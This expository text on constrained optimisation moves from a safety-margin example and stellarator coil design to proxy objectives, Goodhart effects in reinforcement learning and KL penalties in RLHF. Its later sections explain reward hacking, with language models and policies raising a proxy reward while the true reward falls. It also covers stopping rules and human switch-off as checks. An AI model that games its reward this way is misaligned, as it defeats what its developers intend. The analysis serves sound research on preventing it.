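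| 10% | 1.026 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 1.047 | 1.20 |
| 0.1% | 1.062 | 1.63 |

A plate of thickness 1.06 fails 0.13% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve, but could fail up to 10% of the time under another distribution with the same average and spread. Designers can seldom confirm the lower rate from data, because measuring a failure rate of about one in a thousand takes many thousands of plates.

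Ben-Tal and colleagues question whether a probability is always meaningful. PILOT4, for example, describes one decision, and its true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly. Their alternative, robust optimisation, sets a range for the errors and requires the design to meet its constraints for every error in that range. For errors of up to 0.1%, the robust solutions worsened the objective by less than 1% for every problem in the library.

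Someone still has to choose the range of errors to allow for. If the designer allows for thickness errors of up to 0.06 either way, the cheapest robust plate is again 1.06 thick, and it fails if the mill rolls it 0.061 too thin.

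## Stellarator coils: penalties and limits in a real design problem

The coils of a stellarator have hundreds of design variables and at least half a dozen limits, compared with one of each for the plate. Designers usually enforce these limits with squared hinges.

A stellarator is a ring-shaped machine that confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields so that atomic nuclei can fuse. The better-known tokamak depends on an electric current inside the plasma, which can make the plasma unstable. A stellarator doesn't need that current because external coils shape the whole field, but the field has to twist in three dimensions, so the coils usually have to twist too. Designers normally choose the plasma's shape first and then look for coils to match. Many sets of coils give nearly the same field, but most would be impractical to build.

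Coils that are difficult to build are expensive. *Efficient Computation of Stellarator Coils with an Augmented Lagrangian Optimization Method* (Gil, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 50 twisted coils of Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator, took a million hours to complete. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX), at Princeton, went $70 million over its baseline cost of $102 million, and the complexity and tolerances of its coils accounted for 66% of the overrun. *An In-depth Study of Stochastic Stellarator Coil Optimization* (Gallegos, Laljit and colleagues, 2026) adds that NCSX's twisted coils had a tolerance of 1.5 mm and that rising costs contributed to the project's cancellation in 2008.

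### The objective and the penalties

The magnetic field should run along the surface of the plasma without crossing it. With B for the field and n for the direction perpendicular to the surface, the usual objective is the field error:

½ × (average of (B·n)² over the surface) / (average of B² over the surface)

It is zero if the field doesn't cross the surface anywhere. The design variables are the current in each coil and the numbers that describe its shape as a sum of waves. Four coils with 16 waves each have 400 variables. The other coils are symmetric copies of these four.

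Gil and colleagues give rough limits for a power-plant-sized machine:

| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the distinct coils | at most 150–200 m | Cost of superconductor |
| Distance between coils | at least 0.7 m | Thickness of the coils, assembly |
| Distance from coil to plasma | at least 1.3 m | Room for a blanket that absorbs neutrons |
| Curvature | at most 1 per metre (a bend of radius 1 m) | Ease of manufacture |
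| Force on the coil | what the cable can bear | Damage to the superconductor |

Each limit becomes a squared hinge, such as w × max(0, L − L_max)² for a total length L capped at L_max. For curvature and force, designers typically add up the squared violation along the coil, so a short, sharp bend adds little to the total.

A typical problem has 10 to 15 weights, which designers set by hand. In *Reactor-scale stellarators with force and torque minimized dipole coils*, Kaptanoglu, Wiedman and colleagues (2024) started with 11 weights and 7 thresholds, though they could usually drop five of the weights without much effect.

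When the penalty applied to all force, however small, the optimiser bent a few coils into complicated shapes to reduce it further. A hinge penalty that ignored forces below 10,000 newtons per metre gave substantially better coils.

### Multiplying a weight by ten

An older way to choose the weights is to raise them whenever the coils miss a limit. In *Direct computation of magnetic surfaces in Boozer coordinates and coil optimization* (2022), Giuliani, Wechsung and colleagues checked the limits after every 3,000 iterations of the optimiser. They multiplied a limit's weight by ten if the coils missed it by more than 0.1%, then continued, up to 45,000 iterations. They rarely had to raise a weight because they started from weights that had worked in earlier runs. In *Direct stellarator coil design using global optimization* (2023), Giuliani used the same rule in the workflow behind a public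 database of about 200,000 coil sets.

The rule stops raising a weight once the violation is small enough, so the finished coils can slightly violate a limit. Giuliani and colleagues produced four designs, each with four distinct coils. The average squared curvature of a coil could be at most 5, and 15 of the 16 coils ended at 5.00. The coils had to be at least 0.1 m apart, but in three of the four designs the smallest gap was 0.099 m, about 1% too small unless the published table cuts off the last digits.

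### Fixed weights against an augmented Lagrangian

Gil and colleagues replaced the hand-set weights with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts its multipliers and penalty weights during the run. They also ran the standard method 20 times on the same problem, with weights chosen at random near values known to work well. A single augmented Lagrangian run met every limit, while each of the 20 standard runs broke at least one. Three of the 20 broke only the force limit, but by a wide margin.

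The 20 runs are a fair test of fixed penalty weights, but they don't test how well penalties work when the weights are raised during a run, as they would be under the tenfold rule.

Another test in the paper is closer to that practice. It compared the augmented Lagrangian with the textbook procedure of raising the penalty weights in stages, on two plasma shapes with five length limits each. With the augmented Lagrangian, the coils used all the allowed length, and both the field error and the largest force generally fell as the limit rose. With staged penalties, the results were erratic and the coils hardly got longer when the limit was raised. The comparison left out designs that broke any limit by more than 20%. Gil and colleagues don't claim that their method is always better.

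They also compare their method with an earlier scan by Kaptanoglu and colleagues. By their count, only about 41 of the scan's 8,500 runs lay on the best trade-off curve between coil force and field accuracy. They blame this low yield on the choice of weights and the practice of discarding unsuitable designs afterwards.

The low count is weak evidence for that explanation, because if 8,500 designs had random, unrelated scores for force and accuracy, only about ten would be on the curve. The new runs are more convincing. Gil and colleagues ran the augmented Lagrangian method once for each of four force limits, and all four designs were on the curve. Each run took about 40 minutes on one processor core. Six more runs with longer coils reached field errors up to ten times smaller.

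### Which limits the coils reach

The coils reach their length limit more consistently than any other. In three reactor-sized designs with four distinct coils each, Gil and colleagues capped the total coil length at 182, 203 and 243 m, and the optimised coils measured 182, 203 and 240 m. Longer coils can produce a more accurate field, so optimising for accuracy tends to push the length towards the cap.

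Designs differ in which other limits they reach. For a plasma with helical symmetry, one design with four distinct coils had a maximum curvature of 1 per metre, exactly the limit, but its coils stayed at least 1.91 m from the plasma, where the minimum allowed was 1.5 m. A design with five distinct coils for the same plasma had a maximum curvature of only 0.77 per metre.

Moving coils further from the plasma can improve the objective until they reach their maximum length or another limit. The field is uneven close to a coil because the coils are separate loops with gaps between them. Giuliani and colleagues found that longer coils could move further from the plasma, which smoothed the field. The extra distance therefore isn't necessarily a safety margin gained by sacrificing accuracy.

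One design in the paper by Gil and colleagues met none of its engineering limits. It combined two large twisted coils with 16 small circular ones. The table below compares it with a standard design that used weights chosen in advance.

| Quantity | Limit | Augmented Lagrangian | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the large coils | at most 80 m | 80.04 m | 80.47 m |
| Smallest gap between any two coils | at least 0.5 m | 0.46 m | 0.5 m |
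| Smallest gap between large coils | at least 1 m | 0.93 m | 1 m |
| Distance to plasma | at least 1.5 m | 1.43 m | 1.48 m |
| Maximum curvature | at most 0.5 per metre | 0.59 | 1.68 |
| Mean squared curvature | at most 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The standard design met two of the limits, while the design by Gil and colleagues met none. They correctly note that the distances were within 10% of their targets and that their method did better on most measures, including field error. The mean squared curvature was more than twice the limit in both designs.

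The target for the field error in this test was zero, which no real set of coils can reach. Some error therefore always remained, and the optimiser could reduce it by breaking the other limits a little further.

### Turning the objective into a target

Usually, the optimiser minimises the field error subject to limits. Gil and colleagues instead turned the field error into another limit, for example at most one millionth, and set the objective to zero. The optimiser then minimises only violations of the limits.

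They reason that a real machine will have other sources of field error, so there is little point in reducing the calculated error to zero. Once the coils reach the target, the optimiser can use any remaining freedom to meet the engineering limits.

Suppose the plate's thickness must be at least 1 and its cost, which equals the thickness, may be at most 1.2. With a squared hinge penalty on each limit and no other objective, every thickness from 1 to 1.2 has a total penalty of zero. Gradient descent from a thickness of 2 ends at about 1.2, and from 0.5 it ends at about 1. Nothing moves the design towards the middle of the range, so its margin depends on where the search began.

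If the cost limit is 0.8, no plate can meet both limits. With equal weights, the optimiser settles at 0.9 and misses each limit by 0.1. An unreachable target works like an objective because the optimiser always has a penalty to reduce.

Gil and colleagues used this deliberately in their trade-off runs. They set the field-error target at 10⁻¹⁵, far below anything the coils could achieve, to get the lowest error possible. The mixed design with a target of zero had the same kind of conflict.

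The standard augmented Lagrangian applies the multiplier to the violation itself, but Gil and colleagues apply it to a squared hinge, which makes such conflicts harder to resolve. The squared hinge has zero slope at the limit, so no finite multiplier can keep a design exactly on a limit if crossing it would still reduce the field error. This doesn't matter when some design meets every limit, because the total penalty can then reach zero.

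Designers also have to decide how much field error is acceptable. For the plasma with helical symmetry, Gil and colleagues tried a looser target. Compared with an earlier published design, their coils had 38 cm more clearance from the plasma and 52% less maximum curvature. The average field error was 20 times higher, at about 1.2% of the field strength, but the error in the symmetry that keeps particles confined was about 700 times higher. They attribute this to the plasma shape, which is unusually sensitive to field errors.

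A looser target did much less harm to Stellaris, a power-plant concept from the company Proxima Fusion. The field error was nearly four times that of the original coils, but simulated losses of fast particles rose only from 0 to 3.5%. A given field error can therefore affect some plasmas much more than others.

### Coils with manufacturing errors

Gallegos and colleagues studied how much the field error grows when the finished coils differ slightly from the design. They used the NCSX plasma shape and two from earlier work by Landreman and Paul, one with helical symmetry and one with a symmetry closer to that of a tokamak.

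The ordinary method minimised the field error of the undistorted coils. The alternative, called stochastic optimisation, minimised the average field error over 50 randomly distorted copies of the coils. Both methods applied the engineering penalties only to the undistorted coils. The distortions were smooth, with a standard deviation of 5 mm in each direction for the helical device and 1 cm for the other two.

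They then tested each design on 1,000 new distortions. The errors below are in millionths of a tesla squared metre squared and can't be compared between devices, which differ in size and field strength.

| Device | Perfect coils, ordinary design | Perfect coils, trained on errors | Distorted coils, ordinary design | Distorted coils, trained on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helical | 3.3 | 18 | 240 | 160 |
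| Tokamak-like | 5.7 | 7.7 | 69 | 63 |
| NCSX | 260 | 260 | 490 | 480 |

The helical device was the most sensitive. Training on distorted coils made its nominal error more than five times larger but cut the error under distortion by a third. Since no factory makes perfect coils, this is a good trade if real manufacturing errors resemble the simulated ones. Across different starting coils, every design trained on distorted coils also did better under distortion than every ordinary design.

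Splitting the average squared error into two parts helps explain the result. If the distortions shift the field equally in both directions, the average squared error is the nominal squared error plus the average squared shift. For the helical device, the average squared shift fell from about 237 to 142, which more than made up for the increase of about 15 in the nominal squared error. For NCSX, the average squared shift fell only from about 230 to 220.

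Gallegos and colleagues also report a robustness score, the nominal error divided by the error under distortion. The score rose by 729% for the helical device, but this overstates the benefit because most of the rise came from a worse nominal error. They advise looking at the absolute errors as well.

Gallegos and colleagues also measured how much larger the manufacturing errors could be for the same average field error. Averaged over distortions of 1 to 10 mm, the gain was 1.35 mm for the helical device, 0.38 mm for the tokamak-like one and only 0.09 mm for NCSX. A gain of 0.09 mm would have been little help to a project with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. They suggest that the NCSX problem has many local minima with almost the same performance, so choosing among them by training on errors makes little difference.

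When the optimiser used four distorted copies instead of 50, the tokamak-like and NCSX designs often did worse under new distortions than designs optimised without any, because the optimiser had fitted the coils to those four distortions.

These results measure how sensitive the objective is to coil errors. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test how often distorted coils violate limits by coming too close together or bending too sharply. The two problems also behave differently as errors shrink. Halving a small coil error cuts the added field error to about a quarter, but a plate designed to be exactly thick enough still fails half the time, however small the thickness errors are.

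The undistorted coils exceeded the cap on total length by roughly 1% in all six designs in the table, as one would expect from a squared hinge penalty with a fixed weight.

Training on errors also moved the coils further from the plasma. The ordinary helical design came as close as its limit allowed, 0.100 m, while the design trained on errors stayed 0.119 m away. The coils in the other two devices moved outwards too, probably because a distorted coil disturbs the plasma less from further away. Both methods used the same limits and weights, so the extra distance came from the change in the objective.

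## Proxy objectives that leave out something of value

The coil designers put every engineering limit they knew of into the objective, so violating one worsened the score even when the weights were badly chosen. There is no such penalty for losing something the objective leaves out. If that thing competes for a limited resource with things the objective measures, the optimiser can improve the score by sacrificing it.

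### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, called features here. Each feature is something people want more of, and each has a lowest possible value. The rest of the model consists of:

- a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and C rises whenever any feature rises
- a true objective, which also rises with every feature
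- a proxy objective, which rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the others.

The optimiser raises the proxy gradually, passing only through states that the resource limit allows, until the proxy can go no higher. The optimiser may take any route that meets these conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only ad revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

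The best mix sets every feature to 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when ad revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true objective rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly. This happened with every pair of features they tried as the proxy.

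### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

If an omitted feature is above its minimum, lowering it slightly frees some of the resource without changing the proxy. Spending that resource on a feature the proxy counts then raises the proxy. So in any state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum. This is the earlier boundary argument applied to the lower limits of the omitted features.

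The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) had made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the extreme value is always the lowest one, because every feature uses some of the shared resource.

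The argument depends on a shared resource, because if each feature had its own budget, lowering one would free nothing for the others. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, illustrates the difference with the story of a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Buying more machines raises the number of nails without changing their size, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy, but not to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

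Whether pushing a measure does harm also depends on the starting point. A factory that makes giant, useless nails would benefit from a smaller mould. According to the post, most real organisations have already made the improvements that harm nothing else, so pushing any one measure further has to make something else worse.

### An example with two features

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, works through a case with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, the true objective is x + y, and the resource limit is

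2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as much of the resource as the one before, so the best state divides the resource evenly. Each feature is then about 3.32, and the true value is 6.64.

Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y is 0 and x is about 4.25, which gives a true value of about 4.25. Optimising the proxy would therefore leave a world that started at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, worse off.

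The decline doesn't begin at once. The optimiser can first raise x alone for as long as the limit allows, then give up y to raise x further.

| Point on the route | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Resource limit reached | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Gain used up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its highest | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy and the true objective rise together until the route reaches the limit. After that, y falls by 1.5 units per extra unit of x at first, by 4 units at (4, 2) and by 19 units at the end. The last fifth of the proxy's total gain lowers the true objective by 1.75. A reply under *Constructing Goodhart* describes the same pattern for points in a disc, where x is a good proxy for x + y everywhere except on the edge.

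### Adding a soft floor

A designer who realises that y matters could add a squared hinge with a floor of 3. The optimiser then maximises

x − (w/2) × max(0, 3 − y)²

within the same resource limit.

| Penalty weight w | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 10 | 3.62 | 2.94 | 6.56 |
| Hard floor instead of a penalty | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |

Even a weight of 1 recovers most of the lost value. But y still ends slightly below the floor, as it usually does with a squared hinge. The Lagrange multiplier at the hard floor is 8/12, or about 0.67, so a linear hinge with any larger weight would keep y at exactly 3.

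The penalty works well here because the designer put the floor in a good place. Other hard floors give quite different results:

| Floor for y | x | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

With a floor of 1, the world still ends up worse than it was at (3, 3). A floor of 4 is as bad as a floor of 2, since it takes too much from x. Finding the best floor, 3.32, requires knowing how much x and y are worth relative to each other, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

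The designer also has to know which features need a floor. Suppose there is a third feature, z, that nobody thought of. The true value is x + y + z, the limit is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30, and the world starts at (3, 3, 3) with a value of 9. With a hard floor of 3 for y, the optimiser lowers z to zero and raises x to 4.39. The total is 7.39, which is higher than the 4.81 it would reach with no floors but lower than the starting value. Adding a floor of 3 for z would bring the total to 9.81.

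### When an omission is harmful

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser lowers x to zero and raises y to 5, which also maximises the true objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which harm is certain, and Neth calls the one they found Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lowest possible values of the features. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If Compactness holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy pushes the true value below any given level.

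The two-feature example satisfies Compactness. x can't exceed 4.32 however low y goes, because 2^4.32 is about 20. If y could fall to −100, the true value would end at about −96.

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. In the example, y cannot fall below zero, so a world that starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, ends with a slightly higher value of 4.25.

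Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get. If every state is better than some fixed level, the set of states above that level includes ones in which a feature is indefinitely low, which Compactness rules out. Yet proxies can fail for these objectives too. Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that keeps the ranking of states the same. The best state and the proxy's choice don't change, but Compactness no longer holds.

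Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy leads to a state worse than the present one. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank in true value, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so neither requires precise measurements of true value.

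Minimal Balance holds in the two-feature example because the best state has y at 3.32. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. It fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state with y at zero is worth more than 4.25.

These conditions fit the examples better than Compactness does, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once it is clear that the optimiser will minimise the feature, the condition is just the claim that doing so is worse than doing nothing. It is useful in practice for identifying what to check. For a university department that rewards the number of publications, this means checking whether any number of papers could make up for their having no significance at all.

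Neither condition can be used to predict when the decline will start. Neth stresses that these results concern the long run, and a proxy may do a lot of good first. Neth also measures the eventual loss from using the proxy. In the two-feature example, the proxy's choice is about 2.40 worse than the best state. Measuring and maximising the true objective is worthwhile if the loss from doing so would be smaller than that.

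### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, one of which is to prevent the optimiser from changing the omitted features. If y has to stay at 3, x can rise only to 3.58, and every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. They acknowledge that a large and unknown set of features is difficult to protect.

The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as the world changes. On its own, this guarantees very little, because an optimiser could destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice would then be to switch the optimiser off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers omitted features only as far as it needs to in order to raise the proxy.

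People can then choose the proxy by comparing sensitivities. A feature's sensitivity is how much the true value would rise if the optimiser spent a little more of the resource on that feature. At (4, 2) in the two-feature example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the proxy should switch from x to y. If the proxy always consists of the most sensitive features and people update it often enough, the true value keeps rising until the leading sensitivities are equal.

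Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy covers the most and least sensitive features, the optimiser holds all other features constant, and the objectives and limits are suitably curved, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, at least in principle, and to know how each affects true value. People use proxies because they can't do that. The result also relies on Compactness and on holding unmeasured features constant. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure, and that using several proxies at once can help. But if nobody can measure a feature, every proxy may leave it out.

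### Stopping when things get worse

A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. People only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. In the two-feature example, they would stop at (3.58, 3), with a true value of 6.58, slightly below the maximum of 6.64.

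This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the true value may fall from the start. It can also be hard to tell whether the true value is rising or falling, particularly if effects are delayed. If people notice the decline only once x has reached 4, the whole gain has been lost. They may also blame the proxy for a decline that has another cause, such as a natural disaster. Neth considers the approach plausible for public policy, and for AI if the system lets people switch it off.

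The proxy doesn't indicate when to stop optimising. In the example, x keeps rising even while the true value falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about language models. The true reward may begin to fall before the proxy levels off, so a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality that the optimiser can't influence.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero, so stopping early would have saved computation but wouldn't have produced a much better model. The training also pushed the model's answers to the maximum length allowed, another case of an optimiser ending at a limit.

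In the model that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a very capable optimiser of a fixed proxy does worse than the starting point unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true objective. But they prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy improves on the starting point if the optimiser pursues it weakly enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

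The proof doesn't show how to find that proxy or the right strength. The pessimistic half of the result also relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information required would still be impractical.

### Reinforcement learning and the edge of achievable behaviour

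In reinforcement learning, the proxy usually counts the right events but gives them the wrong values. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why maximising such a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it.

They study small worlds with a fixed number of situations and actions, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape. The total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action, so it rises at a constant rate in one direction, as profit did for the workshop.

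The true reward and the proxy each have a direction of steepest increase within the polytope. If the angle between these directions is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the path reaches a wall of the polytope.

The path then has to turn and follow the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Suppose the proxy points into the wall at 30° from the perpendicular, so the path along the wall is 60° from the proxy's direction. A true reward 20° from the proxy is at most 80° from the new path, so it keeps rising. But a true reward 40° from the proxy, on the far side of the perpendicular, is 100° from the new path, so it starts to fall.

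A path can meet many walls, and the true reward may start to fall at any of them. The proxy's rate of increase can only go down from one stretch to the next, so the path turns further from the proxy's direction. More optimisation therefore makes a decline in the true reward more likely, though the risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy more strongly first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They blended pairs of random rewards to get proxies at different distances from the true reward, then trained policies on these proxies with increasing strength. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. The drop in true reward tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward and for policies that gave more weight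 to the future. The number of possible situations had no clear effect on the drop.

The 19.3% figure depends on the mixture of worlds and random rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. People choose real proxies because they seem to track the goal, which should make failure less likely, but people may also optimise those proxies much harder. The experiments do show that a decline can happen without an unusual setup, though most of the proxies tested didn't cause one.

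### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimising. To use it, the designer has to supply an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose the next stretch of the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its steepest possible rate. The angle between the path and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90°. This is possible only when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

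proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × steepest possible rate

At the wall in the previous example, φ is 60° and the proxy rises at 0.5 times its steepest rate. If θ is 40°, sin θ is 0.64 and training stops at the wall. If θ is 20°, sin θ is 0.34 and training continues.

In Neth's two-feature example, the rule stops the optimiser at the highest true value on its route. The angle between the proxy, x, and the true value, x + y, is 45°. The optimiser starts from (3, 3), and the proxy's rate of increase falls from 1 to 0.55 when the path reaches the resource limit. That is below sin 45°, which is 0.71, so the optimiser stops there. A designer who believed that the angle was at most 10° would let it continue to about (4.09, 1.58), where the true value is 5.67, less than the 6 it started with.

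Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if θ is large enough, the true reward never falls before the rule stops training. If the proxy's rate of increase only decreases, the stopping point is also the best point on the training path under the worst true reward that θ allows. In their experiments, the rule always prevented a decline in the true reward.

However, the rule often ends training too soon, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. On average, stopping early lost from 10% of the true reward in the randomly generated worlds to 44% in the grids with a cliff. In the random worlds, the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

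If the angle θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from a costly but reliable check on the true reward, such as expert judgement.

They also describe a method that searches all policies, not just those on one path, for the one with the best worst-case reward. It penalises behaviour that doesn't contribute to the proxy, and the penalty's weight grows with θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, training a policy against the worst reward among those that correlate with the proxy.

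Alternatively, when training reaches the stopping point, the designer can use more information about the true reward to improve the proxy, update the angle, and continue training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy if the angle can be made as small as necessary, which requires a source of information that can eventually identify the true reward exactly.

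## The KL penalty in language-model training

The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues limits the damage from a proxy by ending training early. Developers of language models more often let training continue but add a KL penalty, as in RLHF. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

### Reward models and the objective

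A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. It gives every answer a score. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 10 points higher has a chance of more than 99.99%. The score is a proxy objective, and some answers score higher than they should. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as examples long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words that raise the score when the model repeats them.

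The policy is the language model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability. The reference model is usually a copy from before this stage of training. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the policy's probability of answer y and q(y) the reference model's. Then

KL = sum over all answers of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

This is zero if the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat. Training maximises

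average proxy reward − b × KL

where b is the penalty weight. In practice, the program samples an answer and subtracts b × ln(p(y) / q(y)) from its score, which comes to the same thing on average.

### The best policy for a given weight

With r(y) for the proxy reward, the policy that maximises this objective is

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y) / b) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

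To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = b × ln(p\*(y) / q(y)) + b × ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

b × ln Z − b × (KL divergence of p from p\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if p equals p\* and lowers the total otherwise, so p\* is the only maximum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward answers.

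Suppose the reference model gives a certain flawed answer one time in 1,000. The reward model mistakenly scores it 10 and scores every other answer 0.

| Weight b | Factor exp(10 / b) | Probability of the flawed answer | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 786 | 44% | 2.36 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.43 |
| 0.5 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 6.91 |

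Halving the penalty weight b from 2 to 1 raises the flawed answer's share from about one response in eight to nearly all of them, because the weight acts through an exponential. The flawed answer becomes more likely than not once b falls below 10 / ln 999, or about 1.45. To calculate that threshold in advance, a developer would need to know both how rare the answer is and how much the reward model overrates it.

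### Each weight corresponds to a KL budget

Developers can also set a hard limit, or budget, on KL and maximise the proxy reward within it. Each penalty weight gives the same policy as some budget. Let K be the KL of the best policy at weight b. If another policy had a higher average proxy reward and a KL of at most K, its penalised total would also be higher, so the first policy would not be the best. The weight b is therefore the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, and a small increase in the budget raises the best achievable proxy reward by about b per nat.

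The best policy uses the whole KL budget unless the budget is large enough to include the proxy's overall maximum. In the example, always giving the flawed answer requires a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.91 nats, so the best policy would use all of any smaller budget but only part of a 10-nat budget. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a KL penalty on the mix of perspectives in a model's answers.

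### Differences from a hinge

A hinge penalty is zero across the allowed region, whereas a KL penalty is zero only at the reference model. It resembles a squared hinge whose allowed region has shrunk to a single point. Any departure from the reference model adds to the penalty, whether it makes the answers better or worse, though small departures add little.

The KL penalty also depends only on how far the model moves from the reference model, whether or not the change is harmful. It would limit the probability of the answer that scored 10 just as much if that answer were brilliant. Flaws that are already common in the reference model's answers can become more common with only a small increase in KL. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed answer 20% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 2 and the rest 0. At b = 2, the flawed answer's probability doubles to 40%, with a KL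 of only 0.11 nats. That is about a fifth of the KL needed to bring the rare flawed answer up to 13%.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true objective as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

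They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

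- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
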